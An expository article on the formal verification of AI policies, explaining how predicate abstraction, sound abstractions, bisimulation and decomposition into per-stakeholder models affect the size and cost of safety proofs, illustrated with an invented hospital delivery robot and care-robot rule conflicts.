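# The level of detail a verified world model needs when many parties' constraints are checked

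## How a safety proof uses a simplified model of the world

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. For an AI system that acts in the world, the proof is about its policy, the rule (often a neural network) that picks the system's action in each state. The proof also needs a world model, a mathematical description of the states the world can be in and how the policy's actions change them. A realistic world model has too many states for a computer to examine one by one. Verifiers, the programs that carry out the proof, therefore work on a simplified model that groups states together and keeps only some of the distinctions between them. The requirement determines which distinctions the model must keep. When many people each contribute a requirement, one simplified model may have to keep every distinction that any of the requirements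 needs, and it can grow very fast as requirements are added.

Some checks on a policy don't need a world model. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls these checks step-wise, because each examines a single decision. A step-wise check can show that a robot with an obstacle straight ahead never picks "forward", even with some noise in its sensors. It doesn't cover what happens afterwards, and a policy that passes at every step can still cause a collision later as small errors add up. To rule that out, a verifier has to follow the whole loop of policy and environment and show that no run from a permitted start state ever enters an unsafe state. What follows is mainly about these "never reach" requirements. Checking them takes much more computation than step-wise checks, and Marzari and colleagues note that most methods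 reason about abstractions, or simplified versions, of the loop.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of research proposals with three components. Two are written in mathematics: a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable. The third is a verifier, which supplies an auditable proof certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Formally, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. In the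 simplest case, a "never reach" requirement, the number is 1 if no possible run enters a forbidden state and 0 otherwise. Because the world model can return more than one distribution, it doesn't have to commit to a single prediction of human behaviour. If a pedestrian might do any of several things, the proof has to hold for each of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept an incomplete model of the world, provided that its description of states is fine enough to express the specification and that it covers every future effect that bears on the specification. Beyond that, the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system operates. They also note that a more abstract model may make verification tractable but predictions less accurate. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple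 (2024) explains why the specification depends on the model. Physical harm is an event in the environment, so it cannot be defined in terms of the AI system's inputs and outputs alone. A later section takes up the debate over whether anyone can build trustworthy world models for open-ended settings.

### Why several parties write the specification

An AI system that works among people affects many of them, and the proposals for guaranteed-safe AI call for those people to have a say. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the criteria for acceptable risk should ideally come from collective deliberation. Dalrymple warns that a recipe for AI systems that certifiably obey arbitrary specifications is risky if the specifications do not reflect everyone affected. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the ARIA thesis, Ammann (2026) calls for processes in which diverse groups of stakeholders deliberate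 over safety specifications, and for bargaining methods to combine their preferences.

Those are aims. Work on care robots comes closer to practice. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe how ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users can write formal rules together. Their running case is a prototype robot that helps a person with mild impairments to cook and calls for support after a fall. A care robot may need a camera to detect a fall, and the camera at once raises questions about the privacy of the user and of bystanders. Three of the sample rules are short enough to paraphrase:

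- At meal time, inform the user, unless the user is occupied; in that case remind them later.
- After a smoke alarm, call emergency support.
- If a person is lying on the floor, call emergency support, unless the person does not assent.

Rules from different people can conflict. If the person on the floor does not assent, the fall rule forbids the call for a few minutes, but a smoke alarm during that time makes the call mandatory. Calinescu and colleagues use automated checks to find such conflicts before anyone builds the robot. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a software tool for finding them, with case studies that include drones for detecting tree disease and collaborative factory robots.

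Even when the rules agree perfectly, the world model must include the facts that each of them uses, and these differ from rule to rule. Of the three rules, only the meal rule depends on whether the user is occupied. A model detailed enough for the smoke rule alone could leave out both that fact and whether anyone is on the floor.

### A hospital robot with three constraints

In an invented example, a robot delivers medicines in a hospital. Three parties (stakeholders who contribute a formal constraint on the policy) each specify one thing that must never happen. To write these constraints formally, they need predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about a state.

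| Party | Constraint | Predicates | Forbidden combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety officer | Speed is at most 1 m/s when a person is within 2 m | *fast*: speed is above 1 m/s; *near*: a person is within 2 m | *fast* and *near* |
| Privacy officer | The camera is off inside a ward | *camera*: the camera is on; *ward*: the robot is inside a ward | *camera* and *ward* |
| Fire officer | The robot is never stopped at the fire door | *stopped*: speed is zero; *door*: the robot is at the fire door | *stopped* and *door* |

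A constraint's vocabulary is the set of predicates it mentions. Here each vocabulary contains two predicates, and no two vocabularies share a predicate, although *fast* and *stopped* both concern the robot's speed.

A concrete state assigns a value to every variable in the full world model. In one such state, the robot is 12.4 m along the main corridor at 0.6 m/s with its camera on, the nearest person is 3.5 m away, and the battery is at 71 per cent. Changing only the battery level to 70 per cent gives a different concrete state, though no party would care about the difference.

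### Predicate abstraction

Predicate abstraction discards such differences systematically. *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* (Graf and Saidi, 1997) introduced it for verifying programs and communication protocols whose state spaces may be infinite. The definitions below follow the form used for neural policies in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023).

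Given a set of predicates *P*, the abstract state of a concrete state *s* is the list of truth values that the predicates in *P* have in *s*. Concrete states with the same list belong to the same abstract state, so an abstract state is in effect a group of concrete ones. If *P* contains all six of the robot's predicates, the abstract state for the robot in the corridor has *camera* true and the other five false. Every other combination of position, speed and battery level that gives the same six truth values belongs to that abstract state too.

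The simplified model also needs transitions. There is an abstract transition from group *A* to group *B* under an action if and only if there are concrete states *s* in *A* and *s′* in *B* such that

1. the action can lead from *s* to *s′* in the full world model, and
2. the policy picks that action in *s*.

The second condition restricts the simplified model to what this policy does, rather than everything the robot could do under any policy. To decide whether a transition exists, a verifier passes both conditions to a solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula over numbers and other data can be satisfied. If the policy is a neural network, the formula has to include the network, which makes each query much harder to solve.

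One pair of concrete states, even an unusual one, is enough to create an abstract transition. The original 1997 construction is coarser still. For each abstract state and each program step, Graf and Saidi compute a single conjunction that covers all the successors. A theorem prover tries to show that a given predicate is true in every successor or false in every successor. If it can prove neither, the conjunction does not constrain that predicate.

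Suppose the robot approaches a ward with its camera on, and the camera switches off in the same step in which the robot crosses the threshold. After one step the robot is either outside with the camera on or inside with the camera off. Under the newer definition those are two separate transitions, and both lead to permitted states. The older method's single conjunction has to leave both *camera* and *ward* undetermined, so it also covers the forbidden state in which the camera is running inside a ward. However, the older method remains safe to use when the theorem prover is too weak to prove something true, because the conjunction then only covers more states than necessary. Graf and Saidi used this method to verify a retransmission protocol from Philips without user intervention, whereas earlier proofs had required people to supply powerful auxiliary facts by hand.

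### Why a proof carries over

Both versions are sound abstractions, meaning simplified models that allow every behaviour of the full model. Proving a "never reach" constraint requires only this property of the simplified model.

Suppose the full model contains a bad run, a sequence of concrete states *s₀, s₁, …, sₙ* that begins in a permitted start state and ends in a forbidden one. Each concrete state belongs to an abstract state, and each step between concrete states satisfies the definition of an abstract transition, so the simplified model contains a matching sequence of abstract states. The first abstract state contains a start state and the last contains a forbidden state. A verifier treats an abstract state as forbidden if any of its members is forbidden, so the matching sequence is a bad run in the simplified model. Therefore, if a search of the simplified model finds no bad run,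 the full model has none. This conclusion applies to the start states and policy used in the search; Vinzent and colleagues point out that a different start condition requires a new run of the verifier.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general definition that also covers probabilities. It requires that anything reachable by taking a step in the full model and then simplifying is also reachable by simplifying first and then taking a step in the simplified model.

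Leaving behaviour out of a model has the opposite effect and can hide real errors. *Using Predicate Abstraction to Reduce Object-Oriented Programs for Model Checking* (Visser, Park and Penix, 2000) describes a search for a subtle error, already known to Honeywell, in part of the scheduler of its real-time operating system, DEOS. To save memory, the team at NASA Ames at first disabled features such as creating and deleting threads (the separate tasks that the system schedules) while the system runs. They found nothing and began to wonder whether Honeywell had removed the error by accident. The error occurred only when a thread deleted itself after using much of its time budget, so it could not occur in the reduced model. Once the team restored all the behaviours of four threads and searched to a limited depth, they found the error on the first run.

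Soundness in this sense relates the simplified model only to the full world model, so it gives no assurance that the full world model matches the hospital. It also does not protect every kind of requirement. Graf and Saidi restrict their result to properties of all runs, which excludes "some route to the pharmacy exists", a property of at least one run. Such a route might exist only in the simplified model, which can have behaviours that the full model lacks. Requirements that something must eventually happen have a different problem. Visser and colleagues warn that one extra run in which it never happens is enough to make a true requirement look false. All three of the robot's constraints are of the "never reach" kind, unlike a demand that the robot eventually leave the fire door.

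### Why an alarm may be false

Extra behaviour is also a drawback for "never reach" constraints. Visser and colleagues show how it arises, using a program with two integers, *x* and *y*, that can grow without limit. If only their equality matters, a single predicate recording whether they are equal can replace both. Suppose the program then adds 1 to *y*. If the two were equal, they become unequal. If they were unequal, the simplified model has to allow both outcomes, because *y* might have been exactly one less than *x*. Knowing that *x* never exceeds *y* would rule out equality, because adding 1 to *y* would then always make it larger than *x*.

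The same thing can happen to the robot. Suppose its top speed is 1.5 m/s. The policy brakes as soon as a person is within 4 m, slows the robot to 1 m/s in half a second, and speeds up again only when everyone is more than 4 m away. People in the world model walk at 1.5 m/s at most and never appear from nowhere. The gap between robot and person then closes at 3 m/s at most, so it shrinks by no more than 1.5 m during the braking, and the robot is down to 1 m/s while the nearest person is still at least 2.5 m away. The safety officer's constraint therefore holds in the full model.

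A verifier that tracks only *fast* and *near* cannot prove that the policy is safe. The group "*fast*, not *near*" contains every concrete state with speed above 1 m/s and nobody within 2 m. This includes a state where the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s and a person 2.1 m away is walking towards it. The policy brakes in this state, but a tenth of a second later the gap is 1.8 m and the robot is still moving at 1.4 m/s. This one pair of states creates an abstract transition from "*fast*, not *near*" to "*fast*, *near*", which is forbidden. The verifier therefore reports a violation, although the policy never lets the robot reach the first state.

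A spurious counterexample is a violation that appears in the simplified model but cannot happen in the full one. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg, Jha and colleagues, 2000) describes a method for handling these. If the simplified model has no violations, neither does the full model. If a violation does appear, the method checks whether it can happen in the full model. When it can't, the refinement loop adds a distinction to the simplified model that removes it.

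The predicates in a constraint are therefore only a first guess at the detail its proof needs. The speed constraint needs more than its two predicates, since they don't distinguish a person at 2.1 m from a person at 20 m. The camera constraint might need less. If the policy never switches the camera on, a verifier can prove the constraint by tracking only *camera* and can ignore the location of the wards. Still, the most direct way to serve all three parties is to put all six predicates into one simplified model and check every constraint on it. Must a verifier keep all six distinctions at once, and how much work does that take?

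## Theory: how many abstract states a combined vocabulary produces

A set of predicates divides the concrete states into groups. Mathematicians call this division a partition and the groups its blocks. The safety officer's predicates, *fast* and *near*, partition the robot's concrete states into four blocks, one for each combination of truth values. The privacy officer's predicates, *camera* and *ward*, partition the same states into four different blocks. A block of one partition can contain states from several blocks of the other. For example, the block "*fast*, not *near*" contains states with the camera on and states with the camera off.

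One partition refines another if each of its blocks lies inside a single block of the other. Stanley (2006), in *An Introduction to Hyperplane Arrangements*, calls this the standard ordering of partitions. A joint model that keeps every party's distinctions must refine every party's partition, and the coarsest partition that does so is their common refinement. Its blocks are all the nonempty intersections formed by taking one block from each party's partition. Two concrete states share a block only if no party's vocabulary separates them.

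Suppose there are *m* parties and party *i*'s partition has *bᵢ* blocks. The common refinement has at most *b₁* × *b₂* × … × *bₘ* blocks, which is the number of ways to pick one block from each partition. It reaches this limit when the blocks in every pick share at least one concrete state. It has at least as many blocks as the largest single partition, and exactly that many when one party already makes every distinction the others make. A party with *k* predicates has at most 2ᵏ blocks, so a combined vocabulary of *n* different predicates gives at most 2ⁿ.

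Separate models, one for each constraint, have *b₁* + *b₂* + … + *bₘ* blocks in total. The gap between this sum and the product for a joint model widens quickly as parties are added. If ten parties each have three unrelated predicates, each party has eight blocks, so the separate models have 80 abstract states in total and the joint model has 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

### The count for the hospital robot

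The robot's three parties have four blocks each, so the joint model has at most 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 abstract states. Some combinations are impossible. The robot cannot be both stopped and moving faster than 1 m/s, so *fast* and *stopped* together give only three speed bands: stopped, slow and fast. If the fire door is in the corridor, *ward* and *door* likewise give only three places: in a ward, at the door and elsewhere. *Near* and *camera can each be true or false in any of these situations. This leaves 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 possible states, compared with a total of 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 for separate models.

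The count is 36 instead of 64 because some of the officers' subjects overlap. The safety and privacy officers share no subject, so their common refinement has all 16 combinations. Adding the fire officer multiplies this by 2.25 instead of 4, because both of the fire officer's predicates concern things that the others already partly describe.

A computer can easily handle a model with 36 abstract states. But if seven more parties each add two predicates unrelated to any earlier ones, the joint model grows to 36 × 4⁷ = 589,824 abstract states, while the separate models have 40 states in total.

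### When growth stays far below the maximum

How fast a joint model grows depends heavily on whether new parties describe new things or further divide things already described. Suppose all ten parties care about the robot's speed, and each proposes three speed limits. If all thirty limits are different, they divide the range of speeds into 31 bands. The band containing the robot's speed determines whether each of the 30 predicates is true or false, so only 31 of the about a billion true/false combinations are possible.

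Other predicates relate two quantities. "The gap in metres is less than twice the speed in metres per second" is an example, and on a chart with speed on one axis and the gap on the other, its boundary is a straight line. Each abstract state is then a region of the chart between lines. Stanley counts the regions by adding the lines one at a time. An empty plane is a single region. Travelling along a new line from end to end, one creates a new region at each crossing with an older line and one more at the end. The total for *m* lines is therefore

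1 + *m* + C(*m*, 2),

where C(*m*, 2) = *m*(*m* − 1)/2 is the number of pairs of lines, and so the number of crossings. For 30 lines this is 1 + 30 + 435 = 466. The formula assumes that the lines are in general position, meaning that no two are parallel and no three meet at one point. Lines that break this rule create fewer regions.

The same argument extends to more quantities. With *d* quantities, each predicate's boundary is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. Stanley shows that *m* hyperplanes in general position divide the space into

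1 + *m* + C(*m*, 2) + … + C(*m*, *d*)

regions. Here C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* hyperplanes out of *m*. With *d* = 3, thirty predicates give 4,526 regions, and with *d* = 10 they give about 53 million. Once *d* reaches 30, the sum includes every possible choice and equals 2³⁰.

| What the 30 predicates describe | Possible combinations |
|---|---|
| 30 thresholds on one quantity | 31 |
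| 15 thresholds on each of two quantities | 16 × 16 = 256 |
| 30 lines in general position across two quantities | 466 |
| 3 thresholds on each of ten independent quantities | 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 |
| 30 independent yes-or-no facts | 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 |

### A bound for predicates of any shape

Many predicates, such as "the camera is on", have no straight boundary. A result from combinatorics, the Sauer–Shelah lemma, covers these too. It rests on the idea of shattering. In the present setting, a world model shatters a set of predicates if every combination of truth values for that set occurs in some concrete state. The size of the largest shattered set is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, *d*. The lemma limits the number of possible combinations of *n* predicates to

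C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *d*).

Each term C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* predicates out of *n*, and C(*n*, 0) is 1. *VC-saturated set systems* (2020) notes that the bound is sharp, because if the possible combinations are exactly those with at most *d* predicates true, their number equals the sum.

The lines in a plane also attain the bound. Two crossing lines produce all four combinations of sides, but three lines produce at most seven of the eight, so *d* is 2 and the bound for 30 predicates is again 466.

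For the robot, a shattered set cannot contain both *fast* and *stopped*, or both *ward* and *door*, so the largest shattered sets have four members, for example *fast*, *near*, *camera* and *ward*. With *n* = 6 and *d* = 4, the bound is 1 + 6 + 15 + 20 + 15 = 57, while the true count is 36. The formula comes from a stronger version of the lemma, in which any collection of combinations shatters at least as many sets (including the empty set) as it has members. The formula counts all sets with at most *d* members. The robot's world model shatters exactly 36 sets of predicates, so here the stronger version gives the true count.

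If *d* stays fixed while parties add predicates, the bound grows roughly as *n* to the power *d*, far slower than 2ⁿ. But there are always at least 2ᵈ combinations, because a shattered set of size *d* produces that many. Whenever a party contributes a fact that can be true or false whatever values the earlier predicates take, *d* rises by one and the number of combinations at least doubles. The care-robot rules about meals, smoke alarms and falls suggest that people from different professions will often contribute such facts. Ten such parties produce at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

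### Combinations that the policy can reach

These formulas count combinations that the world model permits. A particular policy may never produce many of them. If the robot's policy satisfies all three constraints, no run reaches a combination that contains a forbidden pair. Removing these combinations leaves 21 of the 36. If the policy also keeps the camera off at all times, at most 13 remain.

A verifier that starts from the permitted start states and follows abstract transitions has to examine only the abstract states it reaches. It may still reach more than 21, because abstract transitions can lead to combinations that the real policy never produces, as in the earlier false alarm about the robot's speed. The search can therefore be large even if few states are reachable in the full model.

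A software verifier also has to track the current position in the program. Jain, Ivančić and colleagues (2005), in *Localization and Register Sharing for Predicate Abstraction*, give the size of the abstract model as *L* × 2ᵏ, where *L* is the number of positions in the code and *k* is the total number of predicates. They warn that tracking every predicate everywhere often makes the analysis intractable. Their tool tracks each predicate only at the positions where it matters, and reuses one Boolean variable for different predicates in different parts of the program. This reduces the exponent from *k* to the largest number of predicates active at any one position. Their five-line example program uses four predicates but never more than two at once, so the size falls from 5 × 2⁴ = 80 to 5 × 2² = 20.

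### The cost of computing the transitions

Even a modest number of abstract states can require a lot of computation, because a verifier also has to work out which transitions connect them. The direct method is to query a solver about every ordered pair of states. The robot's joint model needs 36 × 36 = 1,296 queries for each action, while the three separate models together need 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. If 30 independent predicates produce 2³⁰ abstract states, there are 2⁶⁰ pairs, or more than a billion billion.

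Most tools look for conditions that guarantee a result instead of testing pairs. To find out when *near* will be false after the next step, for instance, a tool searches for conjunctions of current predicates that ensure it, such as "not *near* and *stopped*". Each predicate can appear in a conjunction as it stands, appear negated, or be absent, so *n* predicates give 3ⁿ conjunctions. Lahiri, Ball and Cook (2007), in *Predicate Abstraction via Symbolic Decision Procedures*, compare published ways of searching them. In the worst case, one method may make 3ⁿ solver calls, another *n* × 2ⁿ, and a third 2ⁿ⁺¹. With six predicates, these come to 729, 384 and 128 calls. With 30 predicates, even the third method may need about 2.1 billion. Lahiri and colleagues add that such tools do show worst-case behaviour in practice, and that the solver starts afresh on every call, without reusing work from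 earlier ones.

Lahiri and colleagues avoid exponentially many calls by using a single symbolic run that covers all 2ⁿ subsets of the predicates and stores the answer as one compact expression with shared parts. They do this for two restricted logics. For statements about which terms are equal, the procedure takes polynomial time. For difference logic, which compares the difference between two variables with a constant, it takes pseudo-polynomial time, meaning the time also depends on how large the constants are. The procedure outperformed existing methods on problems from checking device drivers. *Predicate Abstraction with Indexed Predicates* describes the early tools as practical only for small numbers of predicates and reports efficient analysis with methods based on Boolean logic.

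A neural policy falls outside both of those restricted logics because a network adds up many weighted inputs at once. The result doesn't remove the computational burden for the policies that matter here, but it shows that the burden depends on the form of the predicates and the system as well as on the number of predicates.

Restricting the form of the condition that a verifier seeks can also help. *Complexity and algorithms for monomial and clausal predicate abstraction* (Lahiri and Qadeer, 2009) studies the case where the condition must be a single conjunction or a single disjunction of predicates. The paper shows that, for a broad class of logics, finding such a condition is no harder than checking a program in which the necessary conditions are already written down.

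### Exact and Cartesian abstraction

Cartesian abstraction reduces computation by treating each predicate separately. Ball, Podelski and Rajamani developed it for SLAM, a Microsoft project that checks system software, in *Boolean and Cartesian Abstraction for Model Checking C Programs* (2001). It stores one list that marks each predicate as true, false or unknown, instead of the set of combinations that exact predicate abstraction stores. A predicate is marked unknown if it is true in some combinations and false in others.

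Graf and Saidi's method already loses information in this way, and Ball and colleagues give a formal account of it. With *n* predicates, the method makes 2*n* prover calls for each abstract state, which is practical if a verifier handles only the reachable states and there are few of them. SLAM checks programs with recursive procedures, and it has to compute a procedure's transitions before it is clear which abstract states will reach that procedure. Graf and Saidi's method always needs 2ⁿ × 2*n* calls to cover all 2ⁿ abstract states, or about 64 billion calls for 30 predicates.

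The algorithm of Ball and colleagues has a similar worst case but usually makes far fewer calls. For each predicate, it looks for the shortest conjunctions that guarantee the predicate will be true after a step, and the shortest that guarantee it will be false. Once it finds one, it skips every longer conjunction that contains it. A quick check of the program text also rules out predicates that cannot affect the result, usually leaving only a few. Some tools also set a fixed limit on the length of the conjunctions. Thirty predicates have 34,280 conjunctions of one to three predicates, compared with 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, of any length.

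A Cartesian abstraction loses the links between predicates. In one of Ball and colleagues' examples, a step always makes exactly one of two Boolean variables true. The variables might record which of two processes is using a shared resource. After the step, an exact abstraction contains only the two possible combinations. A Cartesian abstraction marks both variables as unknown, so it also allows the combination in which both processes use the resource, and a verifier cannot prove that they never use it at the same time.

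Ball and colleagues recover much of this information. Their tool keeps several lists side by side instead of merging them, and before each step it replaces every "unknown" with both definite values. Information is then lost only where one abstract state has several possible successors. This happens in the earlier example of the robot at the threshold of a ward, where a Cartesian abstraction still produces the forbidden combination. The affected constraint in this example belongs to a single party, so the loss does not depend on the number of parties.

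The false alarms that result differ from those in the previous section. Sharygina, Tonetta and Tsitovich, in *An Abstraction Refinement Approach Combining Precise and Approximated Techniques*, distinguish spurious paths from spurious transitions. In a spurious path, each step has a concrete counterpart, but the steps do not fit together into one concrete run. Removing such a path requires adding predicates. A spurious transition has no concrete counterpart and appears only because a tool approximated the transitions. An extra condition on the transitions removes it without new predicates.

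Sharygina and colleagues show the trade-off on a short program in which every reported error is false. Each method finished with ten predicates.

| Method | Total time (seconds) | Time computing the abstraction (seconds) | Rounds of refinement loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate, removing spurious transitions one at a time | 5.817 | 0.063 | 42 |
| Approximate, with stronger corrections | 1.469 | 0.046 | 12 |
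| Exact | 3.591 | 3.478 | 2 |
| Approximate at first, exact where a spurious transition appears | 0.467 | 0.039 | 4 |

The exact method spent nearly all its time computing transitions, while the approximate methods spent theirs on repeated searches and corrections. The combined method was the fastest, and in tests on real programs it cut running time by up to 90 per cent. These tests used ordinary software, not neural policies.

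### Why the parties' predicates are only a starting point

So far, the parties' predicates have determined the abstract states. But knowing which predicates are true now may not be enough to work out which can be true next. The group "*fast*, not *near*", which caused the earlier false alarm, is an example. The simplified model must split such groups if it has to reproduce the full model's behaviour exactly.

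A partition that achieves this is called a bisimulation. States in the same block agree on every predicate, and if one of them can step into some block, so can all the others. Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer (2024) point out in *Bisimulation Learning* that abstract counterexamples then correspond to concrete ones, so there are no false alarms. An exact model also gives correct answers about whether some route exists or whether something eventually happens, which an ordinary sound abstraction may not.

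The classic way to compute one is partition refinement:

1. Start with the blocks that the predicates define.
2. Choose a block *B*, and split every block that contains both states that can step into *B* and states that cannot.
3. Repeat until no block needs splitting.

The result is the coarsest bisimulation, the one with the fewest blocks.

A simplified version of the robot shows how many blocks splitting can produce. Suppose *near* is the only predicate, the gap between robot and person can be anything above 0 and up to 20 m, and in each step it can grow or shrink by any amount up to 0.5 m. The starting partition has two blocks, "within 2 m" and "beyond 2 m". Of the states beyond 2 m, only those up to 2.5 m can become *near* in one step, so they form a new block. States between 2.5 m and 3 m can reach that block in one step while those farther away cannot, so they form the next block.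 The splitting continues in half-metre bands out to 20 m, and would never end if the gap had no upper limit. The same happens inside 2 m, because some states there can leave in one step and others need up to four. The final partition has 36 bands beyond 2 m and 4 within, so a single predicate produces 40 blocks. If *near* takes 40 values instead of two, the robot's original 36 combinations become 720, even before any splitting for the other predicates.

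Much of this detail only records how many steps remain until something changes. A stutter-insensitive bisimulation omits these counts by ignoring steps in which no predicate changes value. In the example, every state beyond 2 m can eventually come within 2 m or stay outside forever, and every state within 2 m can eventually move outside or stay within forever. The 40 blocks therefore merge back into two. The smaller model can no longer be used to check properties that depend on exact numbers of steps, such as whether a person can be near within three steps.

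Ignoring such steps doesn't always restore the initial partition. Abate and colleagues consider a program that takes two integers and repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger until they are equal. The question is whether the program stops, and its only predicate is whether the two integers are equal. But the states in which they differ still have to be split by whether both integers are positive, because the program eventually stops if they are and runs forever otherwise.

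Exact models are also hard to compute. In *Branching Bisimulation Learning*, Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues (2025) describe partition refinement as the best available method for systems with finitely many states, though it can require a prohibitive amount of computation when there are many states and complicated arithmetic. Their alternative uses sample steps to learn a decision tree that partitions the states, then uses a solver to check the partition on all states. If the check fails, the solver produces a counterexample, which is used in the next attempt.

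An exact joint model for several parties can have more blocks than the product of their separate exact models. If every state has only one possible successor, the common refinement of the parties' separate bisimulations is itself a bisimulation, but this can fail when the environment has a choice. Suppose that in one state the robot can next move either slowly into a ward or fast along the corridor, and in another either fast into a ward or slowly along the corridor. If the safety officer's model leaves out wards, the two states look the same in it, since both allow a fast next step and a slow one. They also look the same in a model for the privacy officer that leaves out speed, since both allow a next step into a ward and a next step elsewhere. An exact joint model has to separate them, because only the second can lead to a fast robot in a ward.

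None of the three constraints forbids being fast in a ward, so this extra split does not help to prove any of them. A sound abstraction is enough to prove "never reach" constraints, and a verifier can often rule out the forbidden states with a few well-chosen extra predicates. Proofs on separate models together prove all the constraints if every model is a sound abstraction of the same world model and policy.

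## Theory: when separate models are enough and when they are not

For a fixed policy and "never reach" constraints, a verifier can prove each constraint on its own model, and that model can leave out whatever only the other parties mention. A sound abstraction therefore doesn't have to keep all the parties' predicates at once, even though the policy has to satisfy all the parties.

### The decomposition result

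A full world model, a policy and a set of start states determine the set *R* of concrete states that some run reaches. Each party *i* forbids a set of states *Fᵢ*, and its constraint holds if *R* and *Fᵢ* have no state in common. All *m* constraints hold if *R* has no state in common with the union *F₁* ∪ … ∪ *Fₘ*.

The proof has two steps.

1. *R* avoids the union exactly when it avoids every *Fᵢ*. A reachable state in the union belongs to some *Fᵢ* and so breaks that party's constraint. Conversely, a reachable state in some *Fᵢ* also belongs to the union.
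2. Suppose a verifier has, for each party, a sound abstraction of this world model and policy, and finds no bad run for that party's constraint in it. A safety proof on a sound abstraction carries over to the full model, so *R* avoids *Fᵢ*. Since this is true for every *i*, step 1 shows that the policy meets all the constraints.

Neither step uses a model that contains all the predicates. *Efficient Verification of Multi-Property Designs (The Benefit of Wrong Assumptions)* by Goldberg, Güdemann and colleagues (2017) proves the first step for hardware designs, where engineers sometimes write thousands of requirements for one circuit.

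The number of abstract states is therefore a sum instead of a product, which for the hospital robot means 12 instead of 36. Extra detail is also added only to the models whose proofs need it. If the safety officer's model also records whether a person is within 4 m, it grows from four abstract states to six, while the same addition increases the joint model from 36 to 54.

A proof covers only the policy the verifier checked. If a developer retrains the robot's neural network after the privacy check, the privacy proof no longer applies.

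### Choosing a policy

The decomposition result applies to a policy that someone has already chosen. Separate models can be misleading when the task is instead to find a policy that meets every constraint.

Suppose the safety officer adds a rule that the robot must stop whenever a person blocks its way. The fire officer still forbids stopping at the fire door. The robot has to pass through that door to reach the wards, and a person can step in front of it at any point.

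| Situation | Safety officer allows | Fire officer allows | Both allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way clear, away from the door | stop or go | stop or go | stop or go |
| Way blocked, away from the door | stop | stop or go | stop |
| Way clear, at the door | stop or go | go | go |
| Way blocked, at the door | stop | go | nothing |

Each officer allows at least one action in every situation, so each rule can be satisfied alone. The safety officer's model records only whether someone blocks the way, and the fire officer's model records only whether the robot is at the fire door. Neither has a separate state for a blocked robot at the fire door, so neither shows that the rules conflict there. A joint model includes that state, where no action satisfies both rules.

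Separate checks still work for any particular policy. A policy that always stops for people fails the fire officer's check, and one that keeps moving through the door fails the safety officer's. But a developer could train one policy after another and see each one fail without learning that none can succeed. Even if each constraint can be met by some policy, there may be no policy that meets them all.

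*A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for tasks that end after finitely many steps and consist of many smaller requirements. If any requirement is unachievable on its own, so is the whole task, and the paper's tool can stop immediately. If each is achievable, the tool still has to combine the results. Keeping one strategy for each requirement is not enough for this, because that strategy may omit actions that another requirement needs. The tool therefore keeps each requirement's winning region, the set of states from which the agent can still succeed whatever the environment does. It merges all the losing states into one and can use the region for one requirement to guide the search for the next, but in the worst case it still has to combine everything.

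*Specification Decomposition for Reactive Synthesis* (2021) gives a condition under which designers can skip this work. If two parts together make up the full specification and share only variables that the environment controls, the full specification is achievable exactly when both parts are. The camera rule and the speed rule meet this condition if designers treat the robot's location as a sensor reading that could take any value, since one rule controls the camera switch and the other the speed. The two rules about stopping don't meet the condition because both control the speed.

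Rules written by real people do conflict in this way. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) examined 233 rules from nine case studies, including care robots, hospital triage and driver monitoring. Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote the rules in small teams. A tool found 20 situations in which the rules could not all be followed, taking less than a minute per case study. Each conflict involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 facts the system could observe.

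The rule writers were co-authors of the paper. They had already reviewed the rules by hand, and the tool does not detect every type of conflict, so unreviewed rules may well contain more conflicts. But if small conflicts are typical, a joint model for resolving one needs the vocabularies of only two or three parties.

Checking the rules in pairs would miss some conflicts. Suppose one rule demands a call within ten minutes, another forbids calls for the first six minutes, and a third forbids them from the fifth minute to the tenth. A caller could obey any two of these rules, but not all three. Calinescu and colleagues recommend two complementary tools, one that compares pairs of rules in detail and one that analyses the whole set. For the conflict between the smoke alarm and the person who does not want help, they suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute, so that a call due within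 two minutes of the alarm can wait until the ban ends.

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives another example, from patient monitoring, in which timing matters. A new consent profile takes effect while a system is tracking a patient's vital signs outdoors. One rule now forbids the tracking and another requires it to continue, so the controller is blocked.

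### Probabilities and trade-offs

Some requirements limit the probability of a violation instead of ruling it out. Suppose a policy breaks each of ten constraints with probability 1 per cent during a shift. The chance that it breaks at least one could be as low as 1 per cent, if the violations always happen on the same runs, or as high as 10 per cent, if no run has more than one. Separate models give the individual probabilities and therefore the upper limit. If the parties accept a 10 per cent risk, separate models are enough. If they accept only 5 per cent, the verifier needs to know how often violations coincide, so it has to track all ten constraints on the same runs. When every individual probability is zero, the upper limit is also zero, which agrees with the decomposition result.

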